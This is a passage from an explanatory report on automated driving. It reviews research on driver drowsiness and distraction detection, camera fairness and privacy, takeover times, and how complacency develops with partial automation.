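PERCLOS was often the best measure compared in simple vigilance tests, but other measures often beat it in driving studies. It seems to be good evidence that somebody is close to falling asleep but weak evidence of moderate fatigue. This matters because a sleepy supervisor may miss things long before nodding off. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* similarly criticizes most existing methods because they generally detect drowsiness only after alertness has dropped markedly.

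One way to improve detection is to compare drivers with their own normal measurements. *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) reports that age and blinking habits strongly affect a person's normal eyelid measurements. Abe reports that the same person's PERCLOS responds similarly to repeated sleep loss, so a personal baseline should help. Euro NCAP allows a system up to ten minutes of faster driving at the start of each journey to learn this baseline before it must detect impairment. But if the driver is already exhausted at the start, the system may learn signs of exhaustion as normal.

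A check before departure might catch some of these drivers. Abe describes a two-week study of night-shift workers in which blink duration and PERCLOS, measured before a drive, best predicted eye closures longer than half a second during the drive. This is some of the most direct support for requiring drivers to be alert before they set off as well as while they drive.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

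A gaze tracker misses cognitive distraction, so it will classify a driver as attentive if they stare ahead while planning a difficult conversation. Deans and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Prendez and colleagues for the American road safety regulator, which concluded that available technology could not detect every form of inattention. The review also reported studies in which drivers supervising automation often responded late to an emerging threat, even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed in the ISO/TS 5283-1 test-track study showed the same outward signs of readiness.

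The EU's separate rule on distraction warnings covers only visual distraction, again because the technology is immature. Manufacturers may add ways to detect cognitive distraction, but they don't have to.

The reverse error is also possible, because a driver who looks away from the road ahead may be supervising well, for example by checking a mirror before a lane change. Euro NCAP counts a long look at a mirror as a distraction but gives cars no points for warning about it.

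A manufacturer that made "the driver is attentive" a condition for the system to operate would therefore, in practice, be limiting how long the driver may look away.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because drivers are usually awake. The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from any real system. Suppose that a driver is truly drowsy in 2% of five-minute intervals. The detector has 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm in 90% of drowsy intervals) and 95% specificity (it stays silent in 95% of alert ones). Over 10,000 intervals:

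| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Alert | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are correct, or about 27%:

$$P(\text{drowsy}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27.$$

This problem does not show up in overall accuracy. The detector is right in about 95% of intervals, but one that never raised an alarm would be right in 98%.

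The example's assumptions are more favourable overall than Euro NCAP's recommendations. Its 490 false alarms are about 0.6 an hour, close to the recommended limit of 0.5. If the detector caught only the recommended 40% of drowsy intervals and gave 0.5 false alarms an hour, about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common drowsiness is. If the same 90%/95% detector is used at four in the morning, and drivers are drowsy in 20% of intervals, about 82% of its alarms are correct. This is a good reason to combine the camera with the time of day and the length of the drive, as steering-based systems have long done. Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than it appears to, because the errors are not independent. If a driver's naturally narrow eyes cause one false alarm, they will probably cause the next one too.

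How much a false alarm matters depends on what the car does next. If it only suggests a break, the driver loses a moment, though Deans and colleagues warn that annoyed drivers may switch the system off. If it withdraws permission to use the automation, almost three in four withdrawals in the 2% example would affect a driver who was fit to supervise. A signal can therefore be good enough to justify a warning but far too unreliable to justify withdrawing permission.

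### Faces that the camera reads badly

A camera may also repeatedly give false alarms or fail to detect tiredness or inattention in the same drivers, for example those with an eye condition. Resting before the next trip wouldn't fix this, which is a serious objection to making permission depend on a camera.

To earn points from Euro NCAP, a manufacturer must show that its driver-monitoring system works for both sexes, ages 16 to 80, a wide range of heights, all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale and eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. It must also work for drivers with clear glasses, beards or face masks. The system may stop working if the driver has very dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe over the eyes or thick eyelash make-up, but it must tell the driver within ten seconds.

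The evidence for such a claim can still be thin. Euro NCAP's dossier guidance suggests testing two people from each of three skin-tone groups and averages the detection rate across them. A system that caught every long glance by four of the six people, but only 40% of those by the other two, would still average the recommended 80%. For this reason, the European Commission prefers its alternative approval criterion, which is based on 95% of participants, but it lets manufacturers choose. Deans and colleagues note that the EU rules have no explicit requirements about such differences between drivers.

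Euro NCAP's list does not include disability. The software may always classify a driver with a drooping eyelid as drowsy, and a glass eye may disrupt gaze tracking. The instructions for one aftermarket fatigue monitor that Deans and colleagues examined exclude people with one eye and people with white eyebrows or heavy scars or wrinkles around them. If the closed-track result holds more widely, the camera may also miss fatigue in 60-year-olds, even with a perfect view of their eyes.

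Manufacturers currently avoid the problem by refusing service. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, for example, will not engage if the camera cannot detect the driver's eyes. Deans and colleagues observe that this works because the feature is optional, so the driver has to fit the technology. Refusing service becomes harder to defend as automation becomes standard in cars, or if some disabled drivers come to depend on it.

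A better reply is to distinguish a driver who is unfit from one whose state is unknown. If the camera can't read a driver's eyes, the car has no evidence that the driver is tired, and it could use other evidence, such as head pose or responses to occasional prompts. This would reduce the unfairness but probably not remove it, because the substitutes may be less accurate or more annoying. Manufacturers could at least publish error rates for each group, so that drivers and regulators could see which groups the system misjudges most often.

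### Who keeps the pictures?

A cabin camera can record much more than signs of drowsiness, including who is in the car and what they are doing. A driver might accept a device that measures eyelid closure but reasonably object to one that sends video to an employer or insurer.

The European Commission's drowsiness rules require the warning system to work, in normal operation, without using biometric information, including facial recognition, from anyone in the car. The system may continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function, and must do so within a "closed-loop system". Deans and colleagues take this to mean that the data cannot leave the vehicle. The distraction rules allow the system to use a camera but forbid it to identify the person.

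However, these limits apply to the warning system and not to the camera. Deans and colleagues quote the Commission's guidance on the distraction rules, which says that other systems may use the same hardware if they comply with EU data protection law. A single camera could therefore feed both a warning system that keeps its data in the car and a fleet system that sends data out. Some aftermarket products are built to send data out. Seeing Machines' Guardian, which companies fit to their vehicles, sends footage of risky incidents to human analysts, who notify the fleet manager if they confirm that the driver was fatigued. This means that strangers and a manager see the driver at work. The human check may well reduce false alarms, although Deans and colleagues found no independent data on it.

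To decide whether the driver is fit now, the car doesn't need to store video. It can process each image, update its estimate and delete the image. But deleting the images makes it harder to settle a dispute after a crash, when the driver may want to prove that the car was wrong to report drowsiness. A short log of the estimated state, the time and the system's response would help, but it couldn't show whether the software had misread the driver's face.

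Some remedies for poor accuracy also conflict with privacy. The car must know who is driving to keep a personal eyelid baseline from one trip to the next, or to check that the driver holds the right licence or training record. Identifying the driver by a key or card would avoid facial recognition but would fail whenever someone borrowed the key or card.

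## How long does a driver need to take back control?

In experiments, drivers usually start to steer or brake about three seconds after a takeover request. Some take more than 20 seconds, and in one study drivers needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver's state can affect how soon they respond, how well they then drive, or both.

### From the request to stable driving

A takeover at Level 3 has roughly six stages, some of which overlap:

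1. The driver notices the request, usually a sound, a vibration or a message on a screen.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver puts down anything they are holding and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. The driver works out what is happening, such as which lane is blocked and whether the next one is free.
5. The driver steers or brakes.
6. The driver settles into stable driving.

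Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) counted steering as deliberate once the wheel had turned by 2 degrees, and braking once the pedal had moved by 10%. Several later studies adopted the same thresholds.

*Takeover quality* is how well the driver handles the situation. Researchers judge it by measures such as how hard the driver brakes or swerves and whether they check the mirrors. Another common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car ever is from a crash if it kept its current speed.

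A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by braking before understanding the scene. Takeover quality is also harder to compare between studies than speed. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of takeover quality but no accepted standard. The indicators can conflict, since a driver who brakes abruptly may stay further from the obstacle but have a rougher and more alarming takeover.

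### Is seven seconds enough?

Gold and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, exposing a crash in their lane. The car issued a takeover request when half the participants were 5 seconds from the crash and the other half were 7 seconds away. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no warning sound. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 people in the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

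| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, automated car | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The acceleration figures combine braking and swerving, so a higher figure means a more violent manoeuvre. Three people in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The middle lane was always empty, but on a real road some of the drivers who didn't look might have hit a car in their blind spot.

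Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers given a shorter warning respond faster but generally less well. The evidence that they respond less well is rather weak, because the difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant. The contrast with manual driving is better supported. Even with 7 seconds' warning, people in the automated car manoeuvred about three times as hard as people who had been driving all along.

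Many later experiments nevertheless gave drivers 7 seconds. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, traces this choice to this experiment and a related one from 2012. But if drivers still performed poorly with 7 seconds, the experiment doesn't show that 7 seconds is safe. Liang and colleagues' review cites later work in which drivers given 7 seconds understood the situation poorly. Recommendations in the studies it covers range from 5 to 15 seconds.

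### Drivers take longer when they have longer

The largest collection of takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied more.

The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so its participants had little reason to hurry. In studies that compared a long warning with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long warning. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, which is sensible but lengthens the measured takeover time.

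In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over repeatedly, without time pressure and only when each driver felt it was safe. They expected most real takeovers to be routine, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit, but the 25 earlier studies they reviewed had mostly tested emergencies. In those studies, drivers had an average warning of 6.37 seconds and took an average of 2.96 seconds to take over.

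Drivers who were only monitoring the car took a median of about 4.6 seconds to take back control, with a range of 2.0 to 25.8. Drivers who were reading took a median of about 6.1 seconds, with a range of 3.2 to 21.0. Having to press a button on a tablet in the centre console may have added to both times, since in many cars drivers can take over by steering or braking.

### The last stage can take 40 seconds

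All these times end at the driver's first action. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports what happened next for 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes. In another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds.

In both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds, then overcorrected, and steered steadily only after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because the driver was inattentive, the driver's gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. This supports the earlier concern about handing control back to a driver precisely because that driver is unfit to supervise. But the six-minute switch-offs were also easier to predict, so the experiment can't separate the effect of inattention from that of surprise.

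Unsteady steering on an open motorway rarely causes a crash, so a warning can be shorter than 40 seconds and still be safe. But a driver who has to steer around an obstacle 5 seconds after taking over does so when their steering is least steady.

### How the driver's state changes the takeover

Zhang and colleagues' comparisons within studies give the clearest estimates of what slows a driver down:

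| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

A driver who is holding something has to put it down and move their arms, which can take longer than noticing and processing the request. The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that a handheld device added only about 0.6 seconds when a statistical model held other conditions constant. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between drivers holding a tablet and those using a fixed screen, although their groups were small. Zhang and colleagues still recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover could occur.

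Tasks that occupy only the mind seem to affect how well drivers take over more than how quickly they do it. Zhang and colleagues found that such tasks made no significant difference to takeover time. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) gave 57 people in a simulator a memory task of varying difficulty and then 7 seconds to avoid a collision. The memory task reduced the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel less safe, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Denser traffic made every measure worse.

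*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier experiments. Drivers who knew more about their surroundings did not always take over faster or better, but mental load and stress seemed to reduce takeover quality. This is a problem for driver monitoring, which is weakest at detecting when a driver is mentally preoccupied.

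#### Drowsiness

There is little evidence on how drowsiness affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues thought it was likely to matter but left it out of their statistical analysis because studies often didn't record it. The best-known average takeover times therefore come mostly from drivers whose fatigue nobody measured.

Automation can also make drivers sleepy. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared supervising a self-driving car with driving manually, in people who had followed their usual sleep schedules. While supervising, participants felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often and reacted more slowly. A driver could therefore pass an alertness check at the start of a trip and then become unfit because of the automation.

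#### Waking from sleep

A Level 3 driver must not sleep, but might doze off anyway. After waking, people experience *sleep inertia*, a period in which they think, react and coordinate their movements less well. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, sleep inertia is worst immediately after waking, and studies disagree on whether it lasts minutes or up to two hours. It tends to be more severe after deep sleep, after earlier sleep loss, or after waking between about 3 and 5 a.m.

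*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study of 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before. In the evening, the participants lay back in a reclining seat and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap while the car drove. The car then raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over. Scalp electrodes recorded whether each person had been awake, in the lightest stage of sleep or in a deeper stage.

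The stage of sleep drivers were woken from affected how they took over, but the length of the nap made little difference. Drivers woken from the lightest stage took longer to take over than those who were already awake. Those woken from deeper stages were not significantly slower than the awake drivers, but they made more driving errors. A car that measured only takeover time could therefore pass drivers who are more likely to make errors.

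Tomzig and colleagues also found that people woken from deeper sleep had a raised heart rate while their brain activity still looked sleepy. They suggest the stress of the takeover caused this. It might also explain how somebody can respond quickly and then drive badly, although the experiment did not test that. The takeover was an easy one, on a straight road with no other traffic. The researchers advise either not waking people from deeper sleep to drive or giving them enough time to recover first.

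#### Age and experience

Studies disagree on whether older drivers need longer to take back control. Some in Liang and colleagues' review found that they did, while others found no difference. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect in six studies that compared age groups directly, even though most of the older groups had an average age of 60 or more. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks. On this evidence, an age limit would be a poor substitute for measuring the driver's state.

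Practice has a much clearer effect. A second takeover is about a second faster than the first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Their averages may therefore understate how long an ordinary driver takes, since that driver could go weeks without a takeover and grow complacent.

Skill also affects the outcome. In *Highly automated driving*, a study from late 2025, good working memory was the strongest predictor of avoiding a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Oddly, people who were better at suppressing impulses were more likely to crash. That result should be replicated before anyone uses it to select drivers.

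### The margin condition

Rødseth and colleagues' rule for ships was that the automation must be able to keep things safe for longer than the operator needs to get ready. For a car heading towards an obstacle, the driver also needs time to complete the manoeuvre. If $h$ is the driver's state, the condition becomes

$$T_{DL} > T_{\text{takeover}}(h) + T_{\text{buffer}}(h).$$

$T_{DL}$ is the warning time the system can give, $T_{\text{takeover}}$ is the time until the driver first steers or brakes, and $T_{\text{buffer}}$ is the time the driver needs after that. In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended warnings implied an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the warning time is for what happens after the driver takes over.

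Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds' warning to take back control, and UN rules also set takeover times. A car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. In the table, the buffer stays at 6 seconds and only the takeover time changes.

| Driver | Takeover time | Total time needed | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.65 s | 8.65 s | 312 m |
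| Average, plus 1.33 s for a handheld device | 3.98 s | 9.98 s | 360 m |
| Median reader in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 6.06 s | 12.06 s | 436 m |
| Slowest driver in that experiment | 25.75 s | 31.75 s | 1,147 m |

The average driver has 49 metres to spare, the driver holding a device has about one metre, and the other two need more road than they have. These figures are only illustrative because they combine results from different studies, and Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would probably have hurried if they had seen a hazard.

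The calculation also assumes the car stays at 130 km/h. If it began to brake at a moderate 2 m/s² when it issued the request, it would stop in about 326 metres, before reaching the obstacle. The condition is therefore hardest to meet when the car can't safely slow down or detects the problem late.

#### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The number of crashes depends on how many takeovers miss the deadline, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to that. Takeover times are usually skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve, which has this shape, fitted their averages better than a normal curve.

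Such a curve, fitted to the medians and spreads in Eriksson's thesis, predicts that about 0.15% of monitoring drivers and 4% of reading drivers would take more than 10 seconds just to make their first input. Reading raises the median by about a third, but it makes missing a 10-second deadline nearly 30 times as likely. The curve probably understates the risk, because it gives a 25-second takeover almost no chance of happening and one driver took that long.

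The published averages also leave out some of the most dangerous cases. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so the mean excludes that driver. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme takeover times, such as that of a sleeping driver, and that their results cannot establish a safe warning time.

#### Could the warning adapt to the driver?

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a suitable buffer. A driver who is reading would get an earlier request to take over than one who is watching the road. The request should not come too early, though, because drivers may take it for a false alarm or return to what they were doing.

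In their 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues found that buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results. But every driver had 7 seconds in total, so only drivers who responded within 1 or 2 seconds had a buffer that long. They may have done well because they were quick, and giving a slow driver the same buffer might not help as much.

An adaptive warning should work well for a planned motorway exit, because the car can announce the exit as early as the driver needs. It can't help with a crash that comes into view 250 metres ahead, which a car travelling at 130 km/h would reach in about 7 seconds. If the car can't lengthen the warning, it has to travel more slowly or operate only with a driver who can take over sooner. This is one of the stronger arguments for making the driver's state a condition of operation.

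### When the system misses its own error

The margin condition assumes that the system detects the problem. If it detects the problem late, $T_{DL}$ shrinks, and if it never does, it issues no takeover request.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study with real cars, included situations that made two cars drift out of their lane. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings were shorter than the fastest group average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection, which was 0.69 seconds. No restriction on the driver's state would make such a warning long enough, so a driver could help only by having already seen the problem.

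At Level 2, taking back control is part of the driver's normal job, and people are not very good at it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, drivers using hands-off automation responded to hazards later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most of the manual drivers had responded before the hazard became urgent.

Seeing the hazard may not be enough to prevent a crash either. The 21 test-track crashes in ISO/TS 5283-1 match an experiment in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The Volvo Cars team ran three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit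 instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

The drivers who crashed had completed the first three stages of a takeover before the hazard appeared, but they failed at the fourth because they didn't understand that they had to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is needed. A longer warning, a better camera or a well-rested driver would not necessarily have prevented the crashes, so miscalibrated trust needs a separate remedy.

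### Do simulator results hold on the road?

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. Simulator quality had no significant effect on average takeover time, which is mildly reassuring, but drivers in any simulator are in no physical danger, so they may respond more slowly than they would on the road. But participants usually expect something to happen and often practise, which makes them faster. It isn't clear which of these errors is larger.

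Eriksson's thesis reports a direct comparison. Twelve people drove a Tesla on British motorways and took over when a screen asked them to, without time pressure. Their median time was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 seconds in the simulator. But the two set-ups differed in other ways:

- The road drivers had received extra training, and a safety driver sat next to them.
- The road drivers could take over by steering, braking or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet.

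The 1.5-second difference may therefore have had little to do with simulation. Very slow responses also occur on the road, where the slowest takeover took 15.41 seconds.

Records from companies' own test vehicles are not much help. Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events on public roads, but its drivers were professionals whose job was to watch for failures.

Simulators are probably more reliable for comparisons than for exact times. If holding a phone delays takeover in a simulator, it very likely does so in a car, though perhaps by a different amount. A manufacturer could use simulator results to decide which driver states need a longer warning, but it would need road data to decide how many seconds to give. That data will be hard to collect for drivers who are exhausted or have just woken up, because researchers can't safely let people fall asleep at the wheel on a public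 motorway.

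## How do attention, skill and trust change with use?

In month-long road trials, many drivers handled their phones, ate or took their hands off the wheel more often as they got used to partial automation. Others did these things from the start. There is much less evidence that drivers lose the ability to drive. A driver can know a system's limits well and still rely on it too much.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

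In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed more jumps as the session went on, and performance had already dropped after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, cites Mackworth's work as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Drivers on a motorway have more to look at than a blank dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to them.

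People also miss things because they are rare, even in a short task. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US accident investigator's report on two crashes, cites an experiment in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

A more reliable system can therefore have a less reliable supervisor, which cancels part of the gain in safety. Suppose an improved system fails a tenth as often, but its driver misses failures five times as often. The risk then falls by half instead of by 90%. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

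Bainbridge finds it ironic that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate. The operator must monitor a machine that does the job better than a person, and take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Some obvious remedies don't work well. Operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and introducing artificial failures would make operators distrust the system. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

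In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four categories:

- *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions.
- *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms.
- *Abuse* is automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role is whatever the machine leaves over.

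Automation complacency, which is poor monitoring by someone who has come to expect the system to work, is a form of misuse. But Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse by designers and managers can promote misuse by operators. If a carmaker automates the steering and leaves the driver with nothing to do but watch, the driver's inattention results partly from the design.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

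The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have lent people cars fitted with cameras and recorded how they drove. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had taken their hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, after a month with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

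*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 29 drivers in the Boston area, who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks and used the automation as they liked. Analysts watched video of driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads, looking for tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

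The table shows how much of the time drivers spent on these tasks.

| | Group A (before the updates) | Group B (between them) | Group C (after both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

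At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction with it then more than tripled. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout. Hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist in group A, but group B almost never took both hands off the wheel and mostly ate or groomed instead.

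The last row of the table calls for caution because Group B's 24.7% amounts to only about nine minutes of distracted driving across ten people. Group A's increase in distraction was not statistically significant, although its increase in hands-off driving was. Some cautious drivers may also have tried the automation and given up on it, which would leave more trusting drivers in the later figures. Reagan and colleagues think this probably widened the difference between automated and manual driving.

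It isn't clear why group C was distracted so early. These drivers drove for more than twice as many hours as either other group, and their cars had newer software, which probably steered more continuously. Their training also emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system performs well may make drivers distracted sooner, but the study can't separate this from the effects of the software and training.

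### Learning when the reminder comes

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot detected hands on the wheel by sensing small turning forces. If it sensed none, it displayed a silent reminder, which escalated to sounds and stronger warnings if the driver didn't respond.

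From the first week to the fourth, silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles of Autopilot use, while escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds before, during and after a silent reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. Drivers who took their hands off again after a reminder did so about a second sooner by the fourth week.

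The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant. IIHS president David Harkey similarly says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Bainbridge's operators did much the same when they wrote down numbers without noticing them.

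Mueller and colleagues analysed only the moments around reminders, so their results don't show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. They also had no usable glance data for about a third of the silent reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

Other evidence suggests that the road matters. In *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, people new to Level 2 automation drove five vehicle models on two interstate highways near Salt Lake City. In the first session, they paid more attention to their surroundings with automation than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention with automation had fallen on the simpler highway, but brain recordings showed no evidence of lower workload or engagement. Reagan and colleagues also cite an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues in which, after six weeks of practice, drivers had a higher workload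 with partial automation than in manual driving. Measuring eye movements may therefore lead to a different conclusion than measuring brain activity about whether a driver has become complacent.

All these studies lasted two months or less. Mueller and colleagues don't know whether their drivers' behaviour had settled by the fourth week, and MIT researchers are following Tesla owners for longer to find out.

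### Do drivers forget how to drive?

Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the ability to judge the size and timing of a control movement. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the expert may perform like a beginner.

Mental skills fade too, because people remember knowledge better if they use it often. Bainbridge distinguishes this long-term knowledge from a sense of what the process is doing now. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that sense. A driver taking over from automation may lack that sense even if their driving skill is intact. This is probably a better explanation than skill loss for the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues saw after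 a few minutes of automation.

The field trials provide little evidence about whether drivers lose skill, because they measured what drivers did while using automation, not how well they could drive without it. In the Volvo trial, people still drove manually for about 62% of the recorded time, so they had plenty of practice. The risk is probably greater for people who leave nearly all their motorway driving to the car, and for people who learn to drive in cars that already steer themselves. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly worried that most people monitoring industrial plants were former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

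A car could require a certain amount of recent manual driving, which would be easy to record, before allowing automation. Bainbridge similarly suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift. The requirement would probably preserve ordinary driving skill better than the skill needed in an urgent takeover, because an hour of manual driving on a quiet motorway gives no practice in steering around a crash.

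### Knowing the limits

The other kind of skill is knowing what the system can and cannot do. Mueller and colleagues suggest that product names, advertising and the system's own abilities may lead some drivers to expect the car to drive itself. They cite a 2020 survey by Teoh in which more people considered hands-off driving safe with a system called "Autopilot" than with systems under four other names. These are first impressions, though, and may change after months of use. But experience doesn't correct every misunderstanding. Mueller and colleagues report that many owners misunderstand lockouts, including some whose own cars have them.

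A system's behavior can also affect what drivers think their role is. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners. In some of their cars, the automation switches off when the driver steers, while in others it stays on. Owners of cars where it stays on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in difficult situations. IIHS takes this as evidence that small design differences can encourage safer habits. But the survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and careful drivers may prefer cars that let them steer with the automation on.

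Drivers who understand a system's limits can still supervise it poorly. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the stationary car's driver. According to NTSB, the Ford's owner had bought it new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and understood the system's limits. The stationary car would have been in view for about 12 seconds, but the owner, who had been following directions on the central screen, looked at the road for a total of only about one second in the last five. Another driver, whose car had no cruise control, had just changed lanes to avoid the stationary car.

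The NTSB attributes the crash to distraction and over-reliance. The evidence for distraction is stronger, because the car recorded where the driver was looking. The driver declined an interview, and the NTSB inferred over-reliance from this behaviour and from the driver's knowledge of the system. The behaviour may not reflect over-reliance, because people also look at maps for too long in cars without automation. Still, a knowledge test would probably have cleared this driver to use the system.

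Instructions have similar limits. The explicit explanations in Victor and colleagues' study didn't prevent crashes on the test track. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers took up other tasks and then failed to recover from an automation failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one. Training seems more useful for correcting false beliefs than for keeping drivers attentive after the system has worked well for weeks.

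### Can a car measure trust?

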